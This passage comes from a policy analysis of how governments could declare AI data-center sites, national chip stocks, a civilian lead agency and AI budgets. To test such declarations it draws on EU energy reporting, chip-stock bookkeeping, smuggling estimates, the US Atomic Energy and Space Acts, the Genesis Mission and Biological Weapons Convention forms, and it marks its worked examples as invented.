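Other Chinese sites have the same problem. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) names the company behind another large project but relies on unnamed people familiar with the plan. Everlyn and colleagues have mapped more than 1,000 Chinese data centers with over 24 gigawatts of capacity. They note that other published estimates of the national total differ by a factor of 15, and that the largest tenant does not file the annual accounts required of US-listed companies. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without information about the customers, the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power.

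### What governments already collect

The EU has the most systematic official reporting. By 15 May each year, operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power must report on the previous year. They give each site's name, owner, operator, municipality, type and opening month, along with its IT power, floor area and energy use. A European government could therefore fill in much of the Harrow Flats entry from these reports. It would have to collect the chip types, the tenants' names and any government use separately.

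The European Commission and the member states keep the data reported on individual sites confidential and publish only totals for each country and for the EU. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2023), which requires the reports, also exempts data centers that serve only defense and civil protection. A commercial data center with one military tenant would presumably still have to report, but without naming the tenant.

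About 770 data centers, roughly 36% of those eligible, took part in the first round of EU reporting, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. The Uptime Institute (2025), a data-center research organization, found that 27% of the reporting facilities in the Dutch data, with 48% of the reported space, had left out their energy use. Confidentiality concerns then compromised the second round, according to the Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026). Other governments should therefore expect gaps in the first AI declarations even from states with nothing to hide, which would make deliberate omissions easier to excuse.

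More of the European data may soon be public. On 21 September 2026 the Commission proposed sustainability labels for individual data centers above the threshold, starting in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council had two months to examine the proposal before it could take effect. The law firm Linklaters' summary of the July draft, *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), describes public labels, voluntary reports from sites under construction and a continued exemption for defense. The location might become less precise, however, because in an earlier draft the European Commission (2026) replaced the municipality with the code of a larger statistical region.

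The United States appears to have no national equivalent, and most of its official records are local. Data centers normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators. The applications, many of which are online, can include the generators' capacity, the address, the owner and even blueprints. But permits describe plans, which can change. The Federation of American Scientists compared company announcements with images of sites in Tennessee and the United Arab Emirates, found inconsistencies, and warned against relying on permits or announcements alone.

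China has published national totals. Hanso (2025), in *More than Meets the AI*, counts 14 national supercomputing centers and 633 "hyperscale and large" data centers in 2023. Other governments cannot check a total of 633 against satellite images without knowing which buildings it includes. China, too, appears to have no public list of sites with their power and users, though its ministries may collect this information internally.

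### Naming the users

For large sites, a declaration would mostly add who uses them and for what. It could name every public body that uses a listed site, however small its share, and every private tenant using more than 5 MW. Private tenants would resist being named, since competitors could see how much computing power they rent. The government could limit this exposure by naming them only to other governments. Doing the same for public bodies would weaken the pledge, which is mainly about them.

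If no public body uses a site, the government should write "no government use" instead of leaving the field blank, as with the explicit "no" in the chemical weapons checklist. A leaked contract could then prove the statement false. The site's stated purpose would be harder to disprove, as it is for training runs.

The declaration would also cover places that researchers have little reason to examine, such as a 7 MW data center in an old office block. Other governments would then know where to look. Satellites probably wouldn't find an undeclared site of this kind, so this part of the declaration would depend heavily on the state's honesty.

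### Whether a site list helps attackers

Publishing the locations of large sites would give an enemy little help in choosing targets, though governments may object on those grounds. Any state able to bomb a data center in another country can also find a campus that draws hundreds of megawatts. Google already publishes a directory of its own data centers. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* marks the buildings, substation, backup power and cooling equipment on images of sites such as Horinger, and the Federation of American Scientists has published the coordinates, to within a meter, of data centers in the United States, China and several other countries.

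The objection is stronger for small sites and for tenants. An enemy who knew that a ministry trained its best model in building 2 at Harrow Flats would know which building to bomb and which company's employees to recruit. The information that would most reassure other governments is also the most useful for sabotage. A state could publish each site's location, power and construction stage, say publicly whether the government uses it, and give the tenants' names to other governments in confidence.

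That would keep the names from terrorists and criminals, but one of the governments receiving them might be the likeliest attacker. India and Pakistan have accepted this risk with their nuclear facilities. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's facilities, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, through several crises. Two countries exchanging lists of AI data centers could make a similar promise that covered only the listed sites. Each would then have a reason to list every site, because the promise would not protect a secret data center. This would work only if both governments expected the promise to hold.

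## Declaring chip holdings

The entry for Harrow Flats lists the types of chip in each building. Other governments would also want a national total, so that they could compare it with the number of chips the country has made and bought. Adding up the site entries would not give this total, because they leave out chips in warehouses, on trucks and at sites below the threshold.

### Four different totals

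A government could honestly give at least four answers when asked how many AI chips it has. The figures below describe an invented country.

| Quantity | H100-equivalents | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that the state owns | 20,000, all at home | Capacity that it rents |
| Chips on its territory | 640,000 | Chips abroad, whoever uses them |
| Chips that its companies hold abroad | 150,000 | Foreign companies' chips that they rent |
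| Capacity that the state rents | 60,000, including 45,000 at home | Chips that it owns |

The 640,000 chips on the country's territory include the 20,000 that the state owns and the 45,000 that it rents at home. Many of the others may belong to foreign cloud companies.

The pledge mainly concerns the 80,000 chips the government owns or rents. If it declared only the chips it owns, it would report a quarter of that. Even OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). About 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 went to government-supported projects it calls "sovereign AI", but Epoch AI notes that companies appear to own most of these too. A government that wanted to rent would have many chips available. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to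 2025 were available to rent.

Outsiders can check the total number of chips in a state's territory more easily than the number its government uses, because chips cross borders and need buildings and power. A useful declaration would therefore give both figures.

Chips that companies hold abroad need a separate line because two governments have some influence over them. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found that companies headquartered in Switzerland occupy nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of these activities takes place on Swiss territory. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one position held by companies headquartered there and four activities on its territory. Liu and Turobov warn that neither a headquarters nor a location establishes government control by itself.

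The term "territory" also needs a definition. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval to enter mainland China. Hong Kong is part of China but has its own customs service. A declaration that covered only the mainland, or only chips in operation, would omit these chips, whose computing capacity is equal to about half of what Chinese companies had legally acquired by the end of 2025.

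### What an H100-equivalent hides

Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speed in 8-bit operations. By this measure, Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s and Nvidia's older A100 as just under a third of one.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines an H100-equivalent by the H100's 16-bit speed. For many chips, using 8-bit speed instead would give the same count. But a chip that matches the H100 at 16 bits and has no faster 8-bit mode counts as one H100-equivalent under a 16-bit rule and about half of one under an 8-bit rule. A government could therefore declare 100,000 of these chips as 100,000 H100-equivalents or about 50,000, depending on the rule it used.

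A total in H100-equivalents also doesn't show how many chips a state has. The invented country's 640,000 H100-equivalents could be about 2 million A100s or 280,000 TPUv7s, and an inspector who counts chips needs to know which.

The measure also leaves out memory and the links between chips, which both affect how well a system runs large models. The H200 is no faster than the H100 on this measure but has about three-quarters more memory. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. A declaration in H100-equivalents would miss much of that growth. The government should list the number of each chip model first and the converted total underneath, so that readers can apply a different conversion rule.

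### The stock equation

Other governments can test a territorial total with the kind of bookkeeping that inspectors use for plutonium:

opening stock + production and imports − exports − retirements = expected closing stock

Suppose the invented country started the year with 500,000 H100-equivalents. It made or imported 200,000, exported 20,000 and retired 30,000.

500,000 + 200,000 − 20,000 − 30,000 = 650,000

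The government declares 640,000 chips. The missing 10,000 are only 1.5% of the expected total, but at the speed assumed in the first example, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days.

The gap may have an innocent explanation. Chip makers usually record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and a data center may not have the chips running until weeks or months later. If 10,000 chips entered the country in late December, customs officers would have counted them before any data center did. Some chips may have failed without anyone recording them as retired. A 5% error in the figure for production and imports would also explain the whole gap, as would a 2% error in the opening stock.

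The worrying explanations are that someone moved the chips to an undeclared data center or secretly sent them abroad. The next year's figures would help distinguish these from the innocent ones. Chips that were in transit should turn up in the next count, and random errors should sometimes produce a surplus. If 10,000 chips go missing three years in a row, the government has 30,000 to explain, slightly more than the 100-day run needs. It should therefore carry any unexplained gap forward, because starting the next year at 640,000 would write the missing chips off.

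Retirements are the easiest entry to abuse, since a government can report working chips as scrap. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues treats broken and surplus chips as working ones until its technical body certifies their destruction.

Even if the figures balance perfectly, the opening declaration may be incomplete, because the equation tests only changes in the stock. If the first declaration left out 50,000 chips in a military warehouse and nobody moved them, the sums would still balance every year.

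Investigators already use this kind of arithmetic. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That left about 50,000 unaccounted for. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

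Trade records can disagree in the same way. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The mismatch may point to smuggling, but customs records give the value of whole servers, not the number of chips inside them.

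### The best public estimates

No government publishes totals like these, so the best available figures are Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, published in April 2026 in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of world total | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | About 20 million | 100% | Leading AI chips only |
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | About 14 million | 71% | 63% in early 2024 |
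| Google alone | About 5 million | 25% | Includes almost 4 million from its own chips (interval 3.1 to 4.5 million) |
| Chinese companies, through official channels | Just over 1 million | Just over 5% | Excludes smuggled chips and rented capacity |
| Smuggled to China | 660,000 | 3% | 90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Everyone else | Just under 5 million | About 24% | Probably overlaps with the smuggled chips, whose first buyers were mostly elsewhere |

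The five American companies are called hyperscalers because of the size of their data centers. Epoch AI starts from chip makers' revenue and uses company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports to divide the chips among owners. Nvidia, for example, has said its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-center revenue, but it does not publish each one's share.

The world total is rounded and rests on an inference. In April 2026 Epoch AI removed about 1 million H100-equivalents that it had double-counted because of an error in Oracle's figures. Epoch AI said the correction was about 5% of the total, and it was almost as large as the entire holding attributed to China.

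"China" in these estimates means companies based in mainland China. The Chinese government's own holdings could be a small or large part of the figure. The estimates don't show the US government's holdings separately either. Epoch AI groups the US national laboratories with other owners, such as smaller cloud companies and businesses that buy their own chips, and has no full breakdown of this group. Government-owned chips, which concern the pledge most, are therefore in the least detailed part of the data.

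Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* counts by territory instead. Using customs records and production data, it estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, roughly twice China's share by ownership. The methods and dates differ too, but a government could truthfully declare whichever of the two figures suited it.

These estimates go out of date quickly. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of the chips it makes for Google, a tenth of the world total at the end of 2025. Annual declarations would soon be outdated, so quarterly ones would be much better.

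### Why new chips are easier to count

Very few factories can make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations (2025). Auditors at these factories could record each chip's serial number before it shipped to one of thousands of possible buyers. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors follow new chips from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly until they are installed in a declared cluster, and that inspectors also monitor production of the specialized memory that AI chips need.

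Older chips have passed through server makers, distributors and resellers, some of which no longer exist or kept poor records. Finding these chips means working backwards from invoices or searching buildings.

This problem shrinks in relative terms as the world's stock of chips grows. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the stock grew at that rate and every new chip were registered, the unregistered older chips would fall to 40% of the total after one year and about 6% after three. But just 1% of the stock at the end of 2025 could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks.

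China is the main exception, because Huawei's chips do not pass through the same supply chain as Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That amount is small globally but matters much more when calculating China's own chip stock. For that calculation, other governments would have to rely on Chinese production figures or estimate production from outside the country.

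### How small a cluster to register

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to be registered. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster is a set of chips in one place, or in several places with fast links between them. The rule takes memory into account as well as speed, so ten H200s would qualify even though they are only as fast as ten H100s.

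Governments would have 120 days to submit a register listing each cluster's location, chip types, quantities and network links, with serial numbers where available. They would update it at least every 90 days. Before moving any AI chips, they would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for the technical body's approval.

The threshold is this low because the treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which 16 H100s could reach in about two years under favorable assumptions. At the slower speed used in the first example, they would need about 500 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. A state that promises only to be open about its largest runs could therefore set the threshold much higher. If the threshold were 1,000 H100-equivalents, the largest unregistered cluster would need about eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP, and a government would have to combine about 30 such clusters to finish in 100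 days. Most universities and small companies would not have to file declarations. The government could still report all the chips that its own agencies own or rent, whatever the cluster size, since there would be far fewer of them.

In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios, recommends rather than predicts a "Plan A" in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) says the two countries would track 98.5% of chips through audited data centers called "whitesites". According to the same summary, the verification technology would take one or two years to develop, and the plan assumes it will be about ten years before computing power that nobody can track becomes practical.

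The target would leave 1.5% of the 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 untracked. That is 300,000, about ten times what the 100-day run needs. This may be acceptable in Plan A, which aims to keep any secret project far smaller than the monitored ones, but meeting the target would not justify a promise that no secret frontier training is taking place.

Neither proposal needs a register of phones and home computers, because no government could secretly use enough of them to train a frontier model. Plan A estimates, as quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, that training one such model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world.

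### The American chip-location bill

The United States may soon require some exported chips to be traceable. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, is meant to reveal whether anyone has diverted advanced chips to places such as China. Exporters might have to rely on site inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

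A computer at a known place can check a chip's location signal by sending the chip a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, though Nvidia has not confirmed this.

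The chip bill was not yet law in late November 2026. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the annual defense bill. Negotiators were considering whether to include the chip bill in the final text. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) expected that text in December. The version of the chip bill that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. It also lists "periodic" audits as one way to comply, but Rehman objects that owners could move chips elsewhere before a predictable visit.

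If it passes, the law will give the US government information about American chips abroad. It will not give other governments information about chips in the United States, and it will not cover Huawei's chips. A declaration also needs more than location. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates checks on where a chip is from checks on who has it and what they do with it. A ping could confirm that a chip is in Malaysia while a customer in another country uses it over the internet.

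### Declaring smuggled chips

Some of the chips a country declares may have arrived in breach of another state's export controls. That state could then use an honest declaration as evidence against the suppliers and buyers.

Smuggled chips could make up about a third of China's total holdings. Epoch AI estimated the number smuggled there through 2025 in two ways. It first added up alleged diversions, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. It also estimated the size of the resale market from the number of sellers and their typical volumes, which gave a median of about 700,000. The combined estimate was 660,000. The resale method builds on work by CNAS (2025), which found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The estimates are uncertain mainly because nobody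 knows how much smuggling investigators miss. Epoch AI's central assumption is that they detect about a quarter.

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces restricted chips through Chinese government records and trade data, and reports that some of the buyers are universities. A declaration that covered public institutions would therefore have to address restricted chips.

If China left these chips out, its declaration would be badly incomplete. They would also be especially suitable for a secret project, because no official sales record shows them in China. At the speed assumed earlier, 660,000 H100-equivalents could do more than twenty of the 100-day runs at once.

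If China instead listed the chips with their serial numbers, American investigators could trace many of them to their first buyers. Selling restricted chips is not illegal in China, so Chinese companies could admit to their own government that they have them. But they would have good reason not to if they expected the US government to see the list, because it could sanction them.

As a compromise, a state could include smuggled chips in its declared total without giving their serial numbers or origins. Comparing that total with legal imports and domestic production would still reveal the smuggling. China had legally imported or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so a declared stock of 1.9 million would show that roughly 700,000 came from elsewhere. Beijing might tolerate this because the United States would learn the scale of the smuggling but not the routes.

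Washington could make full disclosure more likely by promising not to use the declaration for prosecutions or sanctions over chips that arrived before a fixed date. Many in Congress would see this as a reward for smuggling. The date would have to fall before Washington announced the promise, or buyers would have a reason to rush in more chips before the cutoff.

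## Naming a civilian lead agency and publishing budgets

A state could name a civilian agency to lead its frontier AI work and publish what every agency spends on it. This would show which parts of the government use its chips and who paid for them, which declaring its stock of chips does not, although either promise can be worded so that it means very little.

The declaration should say that the lead agency belongs to neither the defense ministry nor the intelligence services. Calling the agency "civilian" would not rule out either, because the CIA is a civilian agency and civilian ministers head most democracies' defense ministries.

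The word "lead" is even vaguer. It could mean that the agency decides which models the government trains, controls the money, owns the data centers and chips, or only answers other governments' questions. An agency that only answers questions might not know about a secret program, so it could sincerely deny that one existed. A stronger clause might read: "No public body may train a model above 10^26 FLOP, or pay anyone else to do so, without the written approval of the Ministry of Science." This would cover rented chips, which a rule about ownership would miss.

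### What civilian control meant in 1946 and 1958

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave a civilian body about as much control over atomic energy as a law can. The Atomic Energy Commission, five presidential appointees confirmed by the Senate, took over the Manhattan Project's plants, materials, contracts and weapons. It became the sole owner of the country's plutonium and enriched uranium, and of every plant that could make them, except research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. Companies could run the Commission's plants under contract, but they needed its permission to subcontract and had to accept frequent inspections.

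The US Atomic Energy Commission was a civilian agency, but it also made nuclear weapons. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, explains that "civilian control" meant one civilian agency managed both military and peaceful nuclear technology. The Commission could make atomic bombs as long as the President consented at least once a year. A military officer had to head its Division of Military Application. A committee from the War and Navy Departments could challenge the Commission's decisions, and the President settled any dispute. By 1967 the United States had 31,255 nuclear warheads, nearly all of them produced under the Commission's oversight.

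The Commission was not open either. The United States could not exchange information with other countries, even about industrial uses of atomic energy, until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked. Congress could also let the Commission account for part of its money "upon the certification of the Commission only", without showing auditors what it had bought. The Commission did have to report to Congress every January and July and keep an 18-member joint committee "fully and currently informed", so the committee's members could know a great deal that the public and other countries could not.

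Twelve years later, the U.S. Congress' *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958* assigned military and civilian space work to separate agencies. NASA, under a civilian administrator, would direct American space activities, except that the Defense Department would direct those "peculiar to or primarily associated with" weapons, military operations or national defense. The President decided which agency got a disputed project, and the two agencies had to keep each other informed through a liaison committee. The committee was too remote from daily work to be very effective, and the Act's amended text lists it as abolished.

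The Space Act required a yearly report on the space activities of all agencies, but the report had to leave out classified information unless the President declassified it. The National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the country's spy satellites, began work in 1961, and the government did not acknowledge that it existed until 1992. During those three decades, the government could have accurately declared to other governments that NASA led the civilian space program without revealing that another agency ran a secret one.

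The two laws suggest that what an AI declaration should disclose depends on how the state organizes the work. If one agency runs everything, as the Atomic Energy Commission did, readers need to know what military work it does. If the lead agency shares the work with others, readers need to know what those agencies do and who assigns each project.

### Who could be the lead today

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump created in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI, is the closest thing the United States has to a national AI program. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order that set it up, compares its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The program is to build a computing platform for "large-scale model training", among other uses. The order doesn't specify how large the models would be, so it is unclear whether training any of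 them would take more than 10^26 FLOP.

The order divides leadership between the Energy Secretary, who carries out the mission within the Energy Department, and the White House science adviser, who provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies. NETL, a research laboratory in the department, reports that the secretary chose Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, to lead the initiative. Gil's position doesn't give him control over other departments' AI work.

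The Energy Department is civilian in roughly the 1946 sense, since it inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons laboratories. The Genesis Mission draws on all 17 of the department's national laboratories, including the weapons laboratories. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) reports that Los Alamos and Sandia, which both work on nuclear weapons, lead 13 Genesis projects in areas such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. Those subjects are mostly civilian, but the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) also lists national security among the mission's aims. A declaration that named only "the Department of Energy" would therefore give China little reassurance. Naming Gil's office and listing the weapons laboratories' AI work separately would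 be more informative.

The Commerce Department has no weapons laboratories. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests companies' models and is their main government contact for this testing. It does not train frontier models, own large data centers or approve other agencies' spending, so it could lead only as a contact point. Congress may give the department more power. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator within the department with the power to block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026.

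Such a regulator could collect companies' figures, as national authorities do for chemical weapons declarations. It would need explicit authority over the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to collect theirs. There is still good reason to keep it separate from any agency that builds models, because such an agency has a conflict of interest when it decides what to declare about its own program. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split those jobs between two new agencies in 1974 largely for that reason.

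| Body | What it directs | Whose money it controls | What it owns | Military work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission, 1946 | All nuclear development | Its own, some without outside audit | Nearly all nuclear plants and material | Made the bombs |
| NASA, 1958 | Non-military space work | Its own | Its own centers and spacecraft | Left to the Defense Department |
| Genesis Mission | Energy Department's part; White House coordinates the rest | Energy Department's part | National laboratories, through the department | Department also develops nuclear weapons |
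| Commerce Department's AI center | Model testing | Its own | No large AI data centers | Tests for national-security risks |
| British science department | Civilian AI policy and research | Its own | Little; universities host major machines | Left to the defense ministry and intelligence agencies |

In Britain, the obvious candidate for lead agency is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which contains the AI Security Institute. The department has more control over civilian research money than over hardware. A declaration limited to what it owned would omit Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer hosted by the University of Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia chips comparable to H100s. Isambard-AI would need about a year and a half to complete the 100-day run in the first example.

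China has no equivalent single agency. The Cyberspace Administration registers public AI services, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the industry, and the Ministry of Science and Technology handles research policy. Since 2023 a Communist Party commission on science and technology has stood above the ministries, while the armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission. *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, identifies two Beijing institutes openly pursuing AGI. If Beijing named one ministry as its lead, other governments would need to ask what authority that ministry had over the Party commission's projects and whether it could see the military's.

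### Whether a civilian lead is worth promising

Americans who want a national AGI program disagree about who should run it. The Special Competitive Studies Project recommends several parallel programs, including a computing cluster on a military base, led by a general and overseen by the President's AI adviser. It argues that the military could get permits and build quickly, and that the government would have ready access to the results.

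In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) prefer the Apollo program, which was civilian and public, to the Manhattan Project as a model. They argue that secret, militarized development would damage public trust and could start a race with China that the United States wants to avoid. Martell makes this argument as a former chief digital and AI officer of the Defense Department.

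The argument combines civilian leadership with openness, but the Atomic Energy Commission shows that a civilian agency can run a secret program. Whether a program satisfies the pledge depends on whether it is fully declared, not on whether a general or the science ministry leads it. A civilian lead still helps, because science agencies are more used to publishing their work and appearing before legislators, but it cannot replace an account of what each agency does and pays for.

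### Five figures for the Genesis Mission

A government can publish a great deal about money without making its spending clear. Here are some of the public figures for the Genesis Mission:

| Amount | What it is |
|---|---|
| More than $5 billion | Commitments from about 15 federal agencies |
| $2.5 billion | Computing power, access to models and other help from companies |
| $1 billion | Energy Department partnership with Japan |
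| $1.2 billion | White House request for the department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027 |
| About $468 million | Ceiling in a Senate draft for Genesis-related work at three of the department's offices |

Most of these figures come from *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026), which reports that both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion request. *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* (Smith, 2026) mentions the partnership with Japan. None of the figures is the amount the government has spent, and they may overlap.

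The $5 billion is the hardest figure to interpret. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that agencies pledged the money and the mission chose 278 projects. The number of projects had grown to 297 by October, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Some of the pledges could be money that Congress had already approved for research. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) writes that Gil has disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission. A published list of transfers would help settle that domestic dispute and show other governments which agencies were contributing.

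The order requires an annual report to the President on the mission's computing platform, research and partnerships with companies, but it does not require the report to be published or to include spending figures.

### A more useful budget entry

The fictional entry below covers the Ministry of Science's program at Harrow Flats, where the ministry rents the 100,000 H100-equivalents in building 2. The entry assumes a price of $2.50 per chip per hour, a plausible rate for an H100 in 2025.

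| Field | Invented entry for 2027 |
|---|---|
| Agency | Ministry of Science |
| Program | General-purpose models for public research institutes |
| Compute purchases | No chips bought; 100,000 H100-equivalents rented from 2027 to 2029 |
| Contractors | Alder Computing; Northway Hosting as its subcontractor |
| Money committed | $6.6 billion, under a contract signed in December 2026 |
| Money spent in 2027 | $2.2 billion |
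| Money carried over from earlier years | $300 million |
| Money from other agencies | $150 million from the Ministry of Health; none from defense or intelligence |
| Free or discounted resources | Access to two companies' models, worth $80 million at list prices |
| Loans, guarantees and tax relief | $1 billion loan guarantee for Flats Property; $200 million in tax relief |

The declaration needs to include both money committed and money spent, because governments sign contracts long before they pay for them. If the ministry declared only its spending, the program would first appear in the figures for 2027, at a third of its full cost. Declaring commitments would show the whole contract in the figures for 2026, before any chips were running. But if the ministry declared only new commitments, the program would be missing from the figures for 2027 to 2029, while the chips were running.

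Money carried over from earlier years can pay for a program in a year when the legislature appears to give it nothing. Under the 1946 law, money that the Atomic Energy Commission had committed by contract stayed available for four more years. In September 2026, the Energy Sciences Coalition (2026), which represents American researchers, asked the government to work with Congress to provide up to $5 billion for AI, quantum technology, fusion and laboratories by redirecting uncommitted money from earlier years, using extra funding, or both. The request was public and concerned ordinary research funds, but a government could use old balances just as easily for a project it wanted to keep secret.

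Readers can use contractors' names to compare the entry with company accounts and the site declaration. The government should include subcontractors above a set amount, since a ministry could otherwise pay a general engineering firm that passed most of the money to an AI company. It should also name both the agency that signed the contract and the one that ultimately supplied the money. The US Air Force's budget has long included money that it passes to other parts of the government, about $44 billion in its fiscal 2024 request.

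Government compute budgets also mix training with ordinary use. A tax office's chatbot subscription helps pay for AI chips but has little to do with the pledge. The declaration could require a full entry for any program that trains models or spends more than, say, $50 million a year on AI computing, and one combined figure for all other programs. At the assumed price, $50 million would rent about 2,300 H100s for a year, far too few for the 100-day run.

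### How money escapes the budget line

A government can subsidize a data center through tax breaks, which it records as lower revenue instead of higher spending. For example, exempting a company from a 6% sales tax on $2.6 billion of servers and network equipment saves it $156 million, which benefits the company as much as a grant of that amount. Many countries publish estimates of what their tax breaks cost, but usually by type of relief and not by recipient.

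Loans can also look small, because the US federal budget records a loan's expected long-term cost to the government, not the amount lent. If the government lent a company $3.8 billion and expected to lose 2% of it, the recorded cost would be $76 million. The Special Competitive Studies Project suggests using low-interest loans, loan guarantees and equity investments for AGI infrastructure, partly to reduce "reliance on limited federal funds". That may be sensible finance, but a declaration would have to give the full amount lent or guaranteed, or it would leave out most of the program.

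A government can delay its spending by guaranteeing a purchase. The 1946 law let the Atomic Energy Commission promise miners a fixed price for uranium ore, so prospectors could raise money and dig before the government paid anything. A ministry could similarly promise to rent a new data center for five years. The company building it would borrow against that promise, and the data center would be running before any rent appeared in the ministry's accounts.

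Companies may also contribute their own resources. In October 2026, Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission's consortium (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). That is about five times the Senate's draft ceiling for the three offices. The Space Act likewise lets NASA accept gifts of services and property, and lets other agencies give it spacecraft and equipment without payment. A budget that counted only cash would omit this help. The declaration should therefore state the quantity of computing power as well as its value, because companies can price their own credits almost as they like.

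The hardest case is a company that trains a model at its own expense because officials have told it privately that a contract will follow. The state has no spending to declare until it signs the contract. Only the register of training runs would cover this case, provided it included private runs.

### Forms that governments already fill in

The Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. Its members agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year, and in 1991 they added a form about programs to defend against such weapons. This form, known as Form A, part 2, is probably the best existing model for an AI budget entry. It asks each state:

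- whether it has a biological defense program, and what the program's objectives are;
- how much money the program receives, and from whom;
- whether contractors do part of the work, and what share of the money they get;
- how the program is organized, with a diagram;
- where the main facilities are, with their laboratory space, funding and numbers of military and civilian staff.

Almost all of this would work for AI if "chips" replaced "laboratory space". The form covers military and civilian funding alike, so a state cannot leave out a program just because its defense ministry pays for it. The questions about contractors also suit AI, since companies would do most of the work.

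In recent years, only a little over half of the convention's nearly 190 members have filed returns, although filing is politically binding. Some returns were seriously false. The Soviet Union filed them from 1987 while running the largest germ weapons program in history. It ran much of the program through Biopreparat, which it disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical organization. Russia admitted to the offensive program in 1992, but the United States has long considered even that account incomplete.

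The United States has also omitted projects from its returns. In 2001 *The New York Times* revealed two of them, a copy of a Soviet germ bomb that the CIA had built and tested and a small germ factory in Nevada that the Defense Department had assembled from commercial equipment. Officials said the work was defensive and therefore legal, but the form specifically covers defensive work. Even a government that takes the exercise seriously can easily omit small classified projects, perhaps because the officials who fill in the form don't know about them.

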